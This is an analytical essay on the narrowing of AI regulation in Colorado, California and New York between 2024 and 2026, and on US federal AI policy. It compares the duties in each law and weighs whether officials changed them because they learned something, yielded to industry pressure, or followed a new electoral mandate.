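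## Colorado's AI law, replaced before it took effect

Colorado legislators passed the state's main AI law in May 2024, postponed it in 2025, and replaced it in May 2026, before anyone had to follow it. The new law is narrower and applies from January 1, 2027. The governor, the attorney general and the senator who sponsored both laws stayed the same throughout, so a change in the party in power can't explain the revision, although it could explain the changes to the EPA's chemical rules.

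### The 2024 law and the promise to change it

Legislators introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, and passed it four weeks later, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a *consequential decision* about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing, education or health care. It required *developers*, who build or substantially modify such systems, and *deployers*, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system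 every year. These duties would have started on February 1, 2026.

Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, The National Law Review reports. Almost immediately, according to The Colorado Sun, he, the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, and Attorney General Phil Weiser cited the technology industry's concerns in a letter promising to revisit the law. The law wasn't due to apply for more than a year and a half, so their promise can't have been based on experience of applying it.

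Duball reports in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that a task force reviewed the law before the 2025 legislative session. Business and consumer groups did not agree on changes during that session or in August, when Polis called a special session and asked for solutions to the law's "fiscal and negative economic impact." Legislators changed only the start date, moving it to June 30, 2026, to give themselves more time to find a compromise. Their wish for a compromise is not evidence that the law was flawed, just as the EPA's wish to reconsider its accident rule was not evidence that the rule was flawed.

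### The working group and the lawsuit

In October 2025, Polis appointed an 18-member working group to draft a replacement. Woodruff (2026) reports in *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* that he acted on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which had proposed a similar format. The group included people from technology companies, other businesses, and labour and consumer organisations. It held meetings that were not fully open to the public, and in March 2026 it unanimously endorsed a draft.

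In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes claims that the law violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. Woodruff reports that Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, while Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes a court's temporary restraining order of April 27. Both accounts can be right if the judge approved what the parties had agreed, in which case the order would not be evidence of what the judge thought about the constitutional claims.

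Rodriguez and other leading Democrats introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1. The bill was almost identical to the working group's March draft, so the lawsuit can't explain most of its content. The lawsuit may explain some of the hurry, but legislators had little time anyway, because the session was due to end on May 13 and the 2024 law to take effect on June 30. A late amendment moved the start date to January 2027, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor*. The Senate took its final vote at 1:30 a.m. on May 12, and Polis signed the bill on May 14.

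### What legislators kept and what they dropped

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers *automated decision-making technology* that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The table compares its main duties with those in the 2024 law.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No such duty |
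| Risk management | A continuing programme run by the deployer | No requirement |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | No requirement |
| Discrimination that a firm discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No requirement |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly to the person, with a description of the system | A clear statement that the system is in use; a public posting is enough |
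| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of system and data on request |
| Correction | Of incorrect personal data | Similar, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Appeal | To a human, if technically feasible | To a trained human, if "commercially reasonable" |
| Liability for discrimination | Existing law continues to apply | Existing law, with fault divided between developer and deployer |
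| Right to cure a violation | A defence for firms that find and fix their own violations and follow a recognised risk framework | 60 days to fix a violation after a notice, until 2030 |

The new law is stricter in a few respects. A human reviewer must now look at the underlying evidence, understand the system's limits and not simply accept its output. Developers and deployers can no longer use contracts to make each other pay for their own discrimination, and the law firm Holland & Knight recommends reviewing contracts with AI vendors immediately as a result. The legislature was also willing to regulate some other uses of AI more strictly, since in the same session it passed a separate law on chatbots, with protections for teenagers and rules on responding to users at risk of suicide.

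But the new law contains none of the 2024 duties to look for and prevent discrimination. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) interprets the rewrite as a shift of attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That description fits the rights people get after an adverse decision, but it leaves out discrimination that individuals can't see. Suppose a hiring system rejects 60% of qualified women and 40% of equally qualified men. Every rejected woman could receive an accurate notice that software had ranked her, but none could tell from it that the system treats women worse. Finding that out takes a comparison of the results for men and women, which the new law doesn't require anyone to make.

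### The case for dropping each duty

To justify calling these deletions learning, officials would need to name something they found out about each deleted duty after May 2024. Polis said he feared the law would hold back innovation and competition, but that concern was about the law as a whole, as were the objections from technology firms and venture capitalists that Axios describes.

The best argument against the duty of reasonable care is legal. The 2024 definition of discrimination made an exception for AI used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and opponents can challenge that kind of provision on equal protection grounds. Legislators could have removed only the exception, but they dropped the whole duty before the court had decided the constitutional questions.

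The EU could say that companies lacked the technical standards they needed, whereas Colorado's 2024 law pointed companies to two existing frameworks for their risk programmes, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization. Companies already following them could have told legislators what this cost and whether it had helped them find bias. But the frameworks don't specify how much difference between groups is acceptable, so companies still had reason to worry about being second-guessed.

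The 2024 law already limited the burden of impact assessments. A company could use one assessment for several similar systems or reuse one written for another law. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt if they met certain conditions. If the remaining requirements were too vague, the attorney general could clarify them by regulation. Small developers had a better complaint, because they got no small-business exemption and had to supply the documents their customers needed for the assessments.

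The duty to report discrimination can't have been expensive for most firms, since a company that found none would have had nothing to report. But it made sense mainly in combination with the assessments. Once companies no longer had to look for discrimination, a duty to report it would have given them a reason not to look.

Companies also no longer have to explain the main reasons for a refusal. That duty could have proved unworkable, because a company may not know exactly why a complex system gave someone a low score. Testing the duty for a year with a few volunteer companies would have shown how often they could not explain a score.

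### Learning from a rule that nobody has applied

The 2024 law never applied, so officials had no evidence of its effects, but they could have looked for other evidence.

Companies had two years to prepare for the law, and preparation can expose faults in a rule, as the carmakers' plans did in *State Farm*. A bank or a large employer could have carried out one impact assessment, then published its cost and the questions it could not answer. That would have been much better evidence than a forecast. Suppose an industry warns of unbearable costs 95% of the time when the costs would be unbearable, and 75% of the time when they would be manageable (both figures are invented). Someone who thought the two outcomes equally likely should, after hearing the warning, raise the probability of unbearable costs only to about 56%.

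Colorado also had a related law to learn from, a statute that already prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms and predictive models. Both AI laws treat insurers subject to that statute as compliant when they sell and manage insurance. Officials could have asked those insurers what compliance had cost and whether it had changed any decisions. Insurance differs from hiring, so the answers would not have been conclusive, but they would have come from companies already subject to such a rule.

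In June 2026, after the repeal, the Colorado Department of Law (2026), which Weiser heads, invited businesses to submit their cost concerns and any supporting research to help it write regulations for the new law. Anyone could also request an official cost-benefit analysis of the draft regulations within five days of their publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Asking the same questions in 2025 would have tested the industry's case against the original duties before legislators repealed them.

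Supporters of the 2024 law also had no direct evidence that risk programmes would reduce discrimination in Colorado, and they passed its new and complicated duties in four weeks. Legislators may reasonably reconsider such a law without waiting for it to do damage. But they revised this one with much the same information as before, which is a reason to call the revision reconsideration rather than learning.

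### Did money change the law?

In the most quoted explanation of the change, Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told a Senate committee on May 5 that the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending (Woodruff, 2026). He said the sum could have paid for a new wing of the Capitol.

The legislator's account deserves some weight because he had taken part in two years of negotiations and knew what other legislators were telling him. But he was also explaining why he had given up much of his own law, and blaming money made that look less like a choice. Four days earlier, a press release had quoted him saying that the new bill struck an appropriate balance. Both statements may be sincere if he meant the best balance he could get.

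Lobbyists' disclosures could test part of Rodriguez's claim. Colorado requires professional lobbyists to report their clients, their income and the bills they work on, so their reported income from AI bills in 2025 could be compared with that in 2026. Industry was already fighting the law in 2025, when it got a delay but no rewrite. If it spent about as much in both years, money alone can't explain why legislators agreed to a rewrite only in 2026. If spending rose sharply before the working group settled its draft, Rodriguez's explanation would become more plausible. The working group's private meetings matter more than the spending totals, because without full minutes nobody outside can check who proposed which deletion or what was offered in return.

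Rodriguez also said that the bill responded to the Trump administration's decision to take a different direction on AI. The administration had issued an executive order threatening state AI laws in 2025 and then joined the lawsuit against Colorado's. Federal pressure probably made compromise more attractive, because a court might have blocked the 2024 law entirely. But it can't have started the revision, because Polis expressed his reservations, and he, Rodriguez and Weiser promised changes, months before Trump won the 2024 election.

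Colorado voters did not elect a new state government with a mandate to loosen the law. Polis later supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to EPIC, while Weiser opposed it. Polis's consistency suggests that lobbying after May 2024 didn't change his mind, but it doesn't show who had persuaded him before then.

#### What the votes and the witnesses add

The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists an unusual coalition of supporters at the committee hearing, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability organisation and the teachers' union, along with the Colorado Technology Association and the state hospital association. An equally mixed group asked for amendments, including the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a trade association for the consumer data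 industry, Consumer Reports, two labour organisations and the research institute Data & Society.

This is good evidence that legislators heard the people the law is meant to protect, but weaker evidence that those people preferred the new law on its merits. Adam Fox, a consumer health advocate who served on the working group, said all sides had made concessions. Representative Javier Mabrey thought the bill did "nowhere near enough" to protect people, but voted for it because some regulation was better than none.

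People in that position would compare the new bill with what they expected to get otherwise. Suppose a consumer group valued the 2024 law at 100 and the compromise at 40, and thought the 2024 law had a 30% chance of surviving the lawsuit and further lobbying. Holding out would then be worth 30, so the group should support the compromise even though it much prefers the 2024 law. Its support would not be evidence either way about whether the duties in the 2024 law were workable.

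Learning is therefore the weakest of the three explanations for the duties that legislators dropped. Industry opposed the duties from the start, its association recommended the body that wrote the replacement, and the replacement removed the parts industry disliked most. This fits yielding to industry fairly well, but it also fits a governor who agreed with industry from the beginning and a legislature that feared losing the whole law in court. Calling the result capture would require, among other things, evidence that industry's actions caused much of the change, rather than Polis's own convictions or the federal threat.

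### Sixty days to fix a violation

The legislature did make one notable change to the working group's draft. The draft gave companies 90 days to *cure* an alleged violation, meaning to fix it before the attorney general could sue. Rodriguez called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card." The final law shortens the cure period to 60 days and eliminates it on January 1, 2030.

If a landlord uses tenant-screening software without telling applicants, the attorney general must normally send the landlord a notice before taking enforcement action. If the landlord starts giving applicants the required notices within 60 days, the case ends. This helps a business that misunderstood a new law, but it also lets a careless business put off complying until somebody catches it. The attorney general can skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations.

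The expiry date schedules a small change to the law after companies have had three years to learn the rules. Until then, the attorney general must report each January how many cases the office has filed, how many cure periods it has offered and how many companies failed to fix violations in time.

However, the reporting duty ends too soon for legislators to compare enforcement with and without a right to cure. The first report is due in January 2028, but on January 1, 2030, the law repeals the subsection that contains both the reporting duty and the right to cure. Legislators are therefore guaranteed only two reports, in 2028 and 2029. They will get no required figures for the last year of the cure period or any year after it, a gap they could have avoided with very little effort by keeping the reporting duty after 2030.

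The reports may still be hard to interpret. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one additional employee. A low number of cases could mean that companies are complying, or that nobody has time to check. The figures also leave out how people fared in the decisions themselves. Companies must keep records for three years to prove that they complied, but this mostly means showing that they gave notices and answered requests, not that their systems treated people fairly. The records would probably not reveal an increase in discrimination under the new law.

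### The attorney general's draft rules

The 2026 law requires the attorney general to adopt regulations on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. It also allows regulations on what "materially influence" means, and that definition will largely determine how many decisions the law covers. The statute says an output materially influences a decision only if it affects the outcome and is a "non-de minimis" factor, which in ordinary legal usage means more than trivial.

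The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible definitions on August 11 and asked the public to choose between them:

- Standard 1 would have treated an output as trivial only if its effect was trifling or incidental, even if other factors mattered more.
- Standard 2 treats an output as trivial if it was not a "substantial factor," and says that this may be so when other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

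Suppose a manager bases 30% of a hiring decision on a software score and 70% on an interview. The score would clearly count under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, the company could argue that the law doesn't apply because the interview played a much larger role. If that argument succeeded, a rejected applicant would have no right to an explanation or a human review.

The department published a revised draft on October 6, after a first round of comments. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomes the department's decision to adopt Standard 2. The Chamber also approves of other changes made in response to the September comments, including clearer ways for a company to show that a person decided independently.

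The department may have learned from comments in those weeks that Standard 1 would cover a great many routine uses of software. But the choice between the standards is a legal one, and nobody had yet applied either version. Carpenter suggests judging agencies against the statute, and by that test Standard 2 seems to narrow the law, since few people would call a factor that decides 30% of an outcome trivial. The department says both versions draw on the law's wording and on how Colorado law has interpreted "de minimis," and a court may agree.

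Business groups didn't get everything they wanted. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final regulations and the start of the duties, but the draft kept the January 1 date. It still required companies to name the sources of the personal data they used, and to disclose scores and rankings to people who asked for them. The Chamber objected to both requirements, and to a 15-day deadline for listing other companies that hold relevant data. At the hearing on October 26, technology and banking groups again asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

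One of the Chamber's objections is strong. The draft presumes that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and then reached the same result. Suppose a tool and a manager would each independently reject 90% of applicants. They would still agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the presumption would cover most decisions even though the tool had influenced none of them. But only the company knows how its manager decided, so it seems reasonable to make the company produce the evidence, and the draft allows it to do so.

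Consumer groups complained that the draft was too weak. EPIC and two other organisations called the proposals a positive step but said companies could use several provisions to escape responsibility.

The Chamber also pointed out that the department had published no quantitative estimate of what the regulations would cost businesses. The Chamber is right to want one, and legislators should have had a comparable estimate for the 2024 duties before repealing them, along with an estimate of the discrimination those duties might have prevented.

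The rulemaking was more open than the process of writing the law. The department published both definitions before choosing, promised to post the comments it received, and held a public hearing. Outsiders can therefore compare each request, including those that failed, with the result. They can't do this for the working group's negotiations over the law.

On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the compliance date for companies of every size. The department had responded to calls for more time by saying that Weiser would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. But Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold, the secretary of state, won the election to succeed him as attorney general. Weiser's assurance doesn't bind her, so she will decide how strictly to enforce the law in its first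 year.

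## AI rules narrowed in California and New York

California's privacy regulator also narrowed its rules on automated decisions in 2025, but unlike Colorado's working group, it had to publish its drafts, cost estimates and replies to comments. Later that year, New York's governor privately negotiated a narrower version of a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Neither state had a new governor, so a change of mandate explains little in either case.

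### California's rules before and after

In 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, a privacy law that created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The law requires the agency to write rules that let people learn how businesses use automated decision-making technology on them and opt out of that use. The agency must also require businesses to assess the risks when their use of personal data seriously threatens privacy.

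The agency formally proposed its rules in November 2024, took comments until February 19, 2025, and issued a narrower text on May 9. Its five-member board adopted that text unanimously on July 24. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) notes that a second round of comments led to no changes, so the agency made the important decisions in April and early May.

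| Subject | 2024 draft | Adopted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered technology | Replaces human decisions or "substantially facilitates" them | Replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions |
| Covered decisions | Include insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services | Leave those out |
| Advertising | Profiling people for behavioural advertising requires a risk assessment and an opt-out | Neither, on that ground alone |
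| AI training | Risk assessment if the system is capable of certain uses; an opt-out for some training | Risk assessment if the business intends such a use; no opt-out |
| Reports to the agency | A short version of every risk assessment, each year | Yearly totals and categories; full reports on request |

The most important change is probably the narrower definition of which software the rules cover. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the definition included software that substantially helps a person decide. The adopted rules cover software only if the business uses it to decide without human involvement. According to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority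 to change the decision.

Suppose hiring software ranks 1,000 applicants and a manager reads only the top 50 files. The rules seem to cover the rejection of the other 950, because the manager never looked at their files. If the manager instead spends ten seconds on each file and always follows the ranking, the employer can argue that a person took part in every decision. A researcher at the advocacy group TechEquity warned that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" (Privacy Daily, *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft*, 2025). The three conditions partly address this, but the employer is still the first to judge whether it meets them.

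### Which objections could anyone check?

The first round of comment drew more than 1,600 pages, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Stall on Automated Decision-Making Technology Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2025). Businesses and their associations had submitted 90% of the comments on earlier drafts, LAist reports, though the agency then held listening sessions around the state. The board discussed the new comments on April 4, and the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) published a transcript.

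#### AI training

The draft required a risk assessment from any business that used personal data to train a system "capable of being used" for certain purposes, such as identifying people. Companies objected that a system may be capable of many things its maker never plans to use it for. Anyone could check this objection by reading the draft. Jeffrey Worthe, a board member, compared the rule to giving someone a speeding ticket for driving a fast car within the limit.

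Worthe suggested covering only businesses that were already using a system for one of those purposes. Staff pointed out that a risk assessment must come before the risky activity, so the board agreed to cover planned uses too. This is a good example of officials learning from comments, because the board fixed a specific fault without making the assessments useless.

But the adopted rules also dropped people's right to opt out of having their data used to train decision-making technology. When staff summed up the board's instructions on training that day, they planned to keep the opt-out and apply the new test to it. The agency later explained that it had refocused this part of the rules on actual decisions and wanted to simplify them. Answering the objection about capability did not require the deletion, though the agency's choices on other subjects may have led to it.

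#### Advertising

One letter claimed that a business would need a risk assessment to show people in Los Angeles an advertisement for a Los Angeles restaurant. Worthe asked whether this was true. Staff replied that the business would need one if it sold or shared personal data to place the advertisement, tracked people's precise location, or profiled them for behavioural advertising. Knowing only that they were in Los Angeles would not require an assessment. More than a dozen states already required assessments for the first two activities, and California kept both requirements.

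The trade association CCIA objected that the statute regulates only *cross-context* behavioural advertising, which draws on people's activity across unrelated companies' sites. The California Privacy Protection Agency published the objection with the other comments. Agency staff disagreed with it, because the statute's wording on automated decisions expressly includes profiling. They told the board that it had the authority and needed to decide whether to use it.

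The board dropped the third trigger without accepting that it was unlawful. The agency estimated that this reduced the number of firms that needed risk assessments by only 2%. Businesses may have cared more about the opt-out, which could have cost them advertising income.

#### Matching other jurisdictions

The agency said it narrowed the definition of covered technology partly because commenters wanted it to match rules elsewhere. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that in April the board chose an option meant to align with Colorado's 2024 AI law. But the adopted definition is narrower than Colorado's, which covered software that was a substantial factor in a decision even if a person made the decision.

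The board's new definition is closer to European data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped write Proposition 24, told his colleagues that its drafters had copied the European language but left out "solely" to avoid a "huge loophole." He now wished they had kept the word. The new definition restores much of a limit that the drafters had deliberately rejected. That counts against the definition if the enacted statute is the benchmark for the public interest, although the statute leaves the details to the agency.

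#### Covered decisions

Mactaggart had also asked the board to remove five items from the list of significant decisions, according to Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025). The adopted rules drop four, including insurance and criminal justice, and limit the fifth, assignment of work, to employees. The agency explained that covering fewer decisions would be simpler for businesses.

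Simplicity is a weak reason because it would justify deleting almost any duty. The agency could have argued that other regulators already oversee insurers, or that insurance decisions do less harm than lending decisions. It offered neither argument for these deletions, so outsiders have no such claim to check.

### What the cost estimates could show

The agency first estimated that the whole package would cost Californian businesses $3.5 billion in its first year. The revisions cut that estimate by about $2.25 billion, or 64%, and the cost of the automated-decision rules by 83%, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The estimated ten-year cost fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

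Part of that fall came from correcting a mistake in the estimate, without loosening any rule. The package also requires cybersecurity audits, and the agency had assumed that only some businesses already followed a security framework that would cut the hours of work by 30%. Because existing law already requires reasonable security, the agency applied the reduction to all of them.

In the final estimate, the audits account for 71% of the ten-year cost and the automated-decision rules for 9%, or about $448 million. Critics quoted the total as the cost of regulating AI, but at least in that estimate, most of it came from other requirements. The agency expects 5,233 firms, a tenth of those under its rules, to have to comply with the automated-decision rules. It bases that share on its "knowledge and expertise," which outsiders can't test.

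The estimated benefits are harder to believe. The ten-year total rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the revisions made the audits shorter and phased them in later. The agency says that reductions in cybercrime accumulate, but this doesn't explain why lighter audits would prevent more of it.

The agency also put no dollar value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules, such as catching an unfair rejection. So its figures, like the European Commission's estimate for the AI Act, include what businesses save when the rules are narrowed but not what the public might lose.

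### The governor, the legislators and the threat of lawsuits

On February 19, 2025, 18 of California's 120 legislators criticised the draft in a letter, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (Members of the California Legislature, 2025). Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the lead signer, confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) had written it (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule*, 2025). The day before the legislators' letter, CalChamber (2025) had sent the agency its own objections about costs and legal authority.

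The letter is known to have come from the Chamber, though it is unusual to know a text's origin for certain. The letter is therefore poor evidence that the legislators had reached the Chamber's view independently, and the board in effect heard from the Chamber twice. But the 18 legislators still chose to sign, and the letter's origin doesn't show that the letter changed the board's mind.

Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board on April 23, urging it to stay within its mandate and warning of substantial costs. The board had already decided on April 4 to narrow the rules, so his letter can't have caused that decision, which he said he was pleased about. But he also wrote that his office had relayed its concerns to the agency's staff "over the last year," according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*. Those earlier conversations could have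 influenced the decision, and the published drafts and comments don't show what anyone said in them.

A coalition also pressed the agency from the other side, urging it in an April 15 letter published by EPIC (2025) not to abandon or significantly scale back rules that voters had ordered. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, and Mactaggart both voted to adopt the rules, though Urban worried that the May draft had cut them "to the bone" and Mactaggart still found them too broad, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

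Mactaggart mainly argued in April that businesses would sue and win. He described a "wall of comments" from leading law firms that cited precedents and explained how they would attack the rules. When he asked for a public report on the legal risks, Urban and the staff replied that the agency's lawyers had already given the board confidential advice.

Because of that confidentiality, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers thought the rules were unlawful or thought they were lawful but expensive to defend. In the first case, the board was correcting a mistake. In the second, it was giving way to opponents who could afford a long lawsuit. Urban said the agency had the authority, which makes the second explanation more plausible for some of the changes, but she was defending the draft when she said it.

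Another of Worthe's reasons for caution was that a regulator can tighten a rule later more easily than it can loosen one. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the agency said it might revisit the definitions, and that its director, Tom Kemp, said it could make adjustments based on data. Businesses will report how many risk assessments they conduct for each kind of activity, but only for activities that remain under the rules. Those figures won't show whether software treats people badly when it is used in insurance or only advises a human.

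The agency also deleted a requirement to evaluate certain systems that analyse people's faces, voices or bodies. Consumer Reports (2025) asked it to restore the checks on whether such systems work and whether they discriminate. The agency refused, although those checks would have produced some of the evidence it needs to decide whether to tighten the rules.

Nearly all the revisions before adoption reduced what businesses had to do, but industry did not get everything it wanted. After the vote, CalChamber (2025) predicted significant harm to California's economy. The test of intent for AI training looks like a result of the regulator learning. The shorter lists of covered technology and decisions fit better with yielding to industry, or with a cautious board's fear of litigation.

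### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It regulates the developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California adopted its own frontier AI law, SB 53, in September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after legislators agreed to change it. They enacted the changes in March 2026 through what New York calls a *chapter amendment*.

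| Subject | New York bill, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | New York law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before release | A safety protocol, and no release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published safety framework and a report on the model | Much like California; no such ban |
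| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New oversight office | No | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

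The June bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, for example from a weapon a model helped someone build. It would have let the state punish a developer for releasing a model that was too dangerous. The amended law, like California's, mainly requires developers to publish a framework for managing such risks and to follow it.

The new revenue threshold changes which companies have the most duties. A start-up that spends $150 million training a model and earns $40 million a year would have had all the duties in the June bill. It is now exempt from the heaviest ones, including publishing a safety framework. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's model is, though it is a reasonable guide to what the company can afford.

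Technology trade associations opposed the bill, among them Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress. More than 150 parents signed a letter asking Governor Hochul to approve the bill unchanged. These facts do not show what influenced her decision.

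### How much does matching California explain?

Hochul said publicly that New York was building on California's framework to create a common standard while the federal government failed to act. This argument is serious because a company that writes two different safety documents about one model spends more without necessarily making the model safer. SB 53 was also new information, since California adopted it three months after New York's legislature voted.

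Hochul and the legislators made their deal before California's SB 53 took effect, so they could not yet have known whether California's approach worked. But New York did borrow some public reasoning along with the text, because SB 53 drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024.

Matching California is a good explanation for the shared definitions and the content of the published documents, but a poor one for the lower penalties. A company that obeys both laws pays no fines, so a higher maximum in New York would not add to its compliance costs. A lower maximum, however, can encourage violations by making them profitable. Suppose a violation saves a company $3 million and carries a 50% chance of the maximum fine for a first offence. The expected fine was $5 million under the June bill and is $500,000 under the amended law.

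Removing the ban on dangerous releases made the two laws more alike, but a company could have obeyed the ban and SB 53 at the same time. Critics argued more persuasively that nobody could say in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. Legislators could have addressed this by defining "unreasonable" more precisely or asking a regulator to do so.

Under the June bill, New York's duties would have begun in March 2026, about three months after Hochul signed it. The amended law delays them until 2027. Matching California doesn't explain the delay, because California's law applied from January 2026. The new oversight office needs time to hire staff, which could plausibly justify delaying its work, but developers could have published their safety frameworks without the office.

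New York was also stricter than California in creating that office and keeping the shorter 72-hour deadline. According to press reports in December 2025, Hochul's staff had first proposed replacing almost the whole bill with California's text. If so, legislators won some concessions. But the deadline applies to fewer events than it would have under the June bill, because the amended law largely follows California's definition of a reportable incident. Under that definition, the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The June bill would also have covered a theft that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

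### What an outsider can and can't find out

California's procedure lets an outsider follow an objection from a company's letter through the staff's answer to the final wording. Tracing objections this way shows that the complaint about AI training was sound, the restaurant example was exaggerated, and the agency gave little reason for leaving out insurance. The agency's 58-page statement of reasons can also mislead, because it justifies nearly every change but many of the justifications merely repeat that fewer duties are simpler.

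In New York, outsiders can compare the June bill, SB 53 and the amended law, but they can't see which alternatives the negotiators rejected or who asked for each change. That secrecy is weak evidence of yielding, because New York's governors often settle amendments in private, including on bills that no industry opposes. But outsiders can't tell whether the lower penalties were a concession to AI companies, a trade for the new office, or copied from California. Hochul could have cleared up much of this by publishing a one-page list of the changes with a reason for each.

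Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* reports that California's rules have received final approval. They took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the rules on automated decisions, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect the same day. Californian businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess the risks of activities already under way, and until April 1, 2028, to send the agency their first figures.

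## US federal AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the governments of California and New York, the federal government changed hands while officials were revising AI policy. President Trump repealed his predecessor's main order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and his administration then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In June 2026 the administration asked companies to submit their most capable models for government testing, and ten days later it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The 2024 election explains the repeal well, but it doesn't explain why a government elected to deregulate AI later tightened its policy.

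### Repealing the Biden order

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required companies to report to the Commerce Department any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

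By September 2024 the Department of Commerce had collected its first survey responses from major AI developers and cloud providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. It then proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not adopted it when Trump took office. The department said that autumn that companies had reported test results, training plans and large computing clusters. The law authorizing the survey keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell what officials learned from them.

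Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of his inauguration, which ended the reporting it required. He published no evaluation of the first reports, and a president doesn't need one to revoke a predecessor's order. There is little sign of learning, but the evidence for a change of mandate is unusually clear. The Republican platform had promised in 2024 to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation." Technology investors who supported Trump may have helped to get that promise included, but voters could read it before the election.

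### Trying to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to seek a federal law overriding state AI rules. In May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those rules to Trump's budget bill, which the House passed 215 to 214. The vote is poor evidence of support for the ban, because Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it.

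Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. In December, Republican leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

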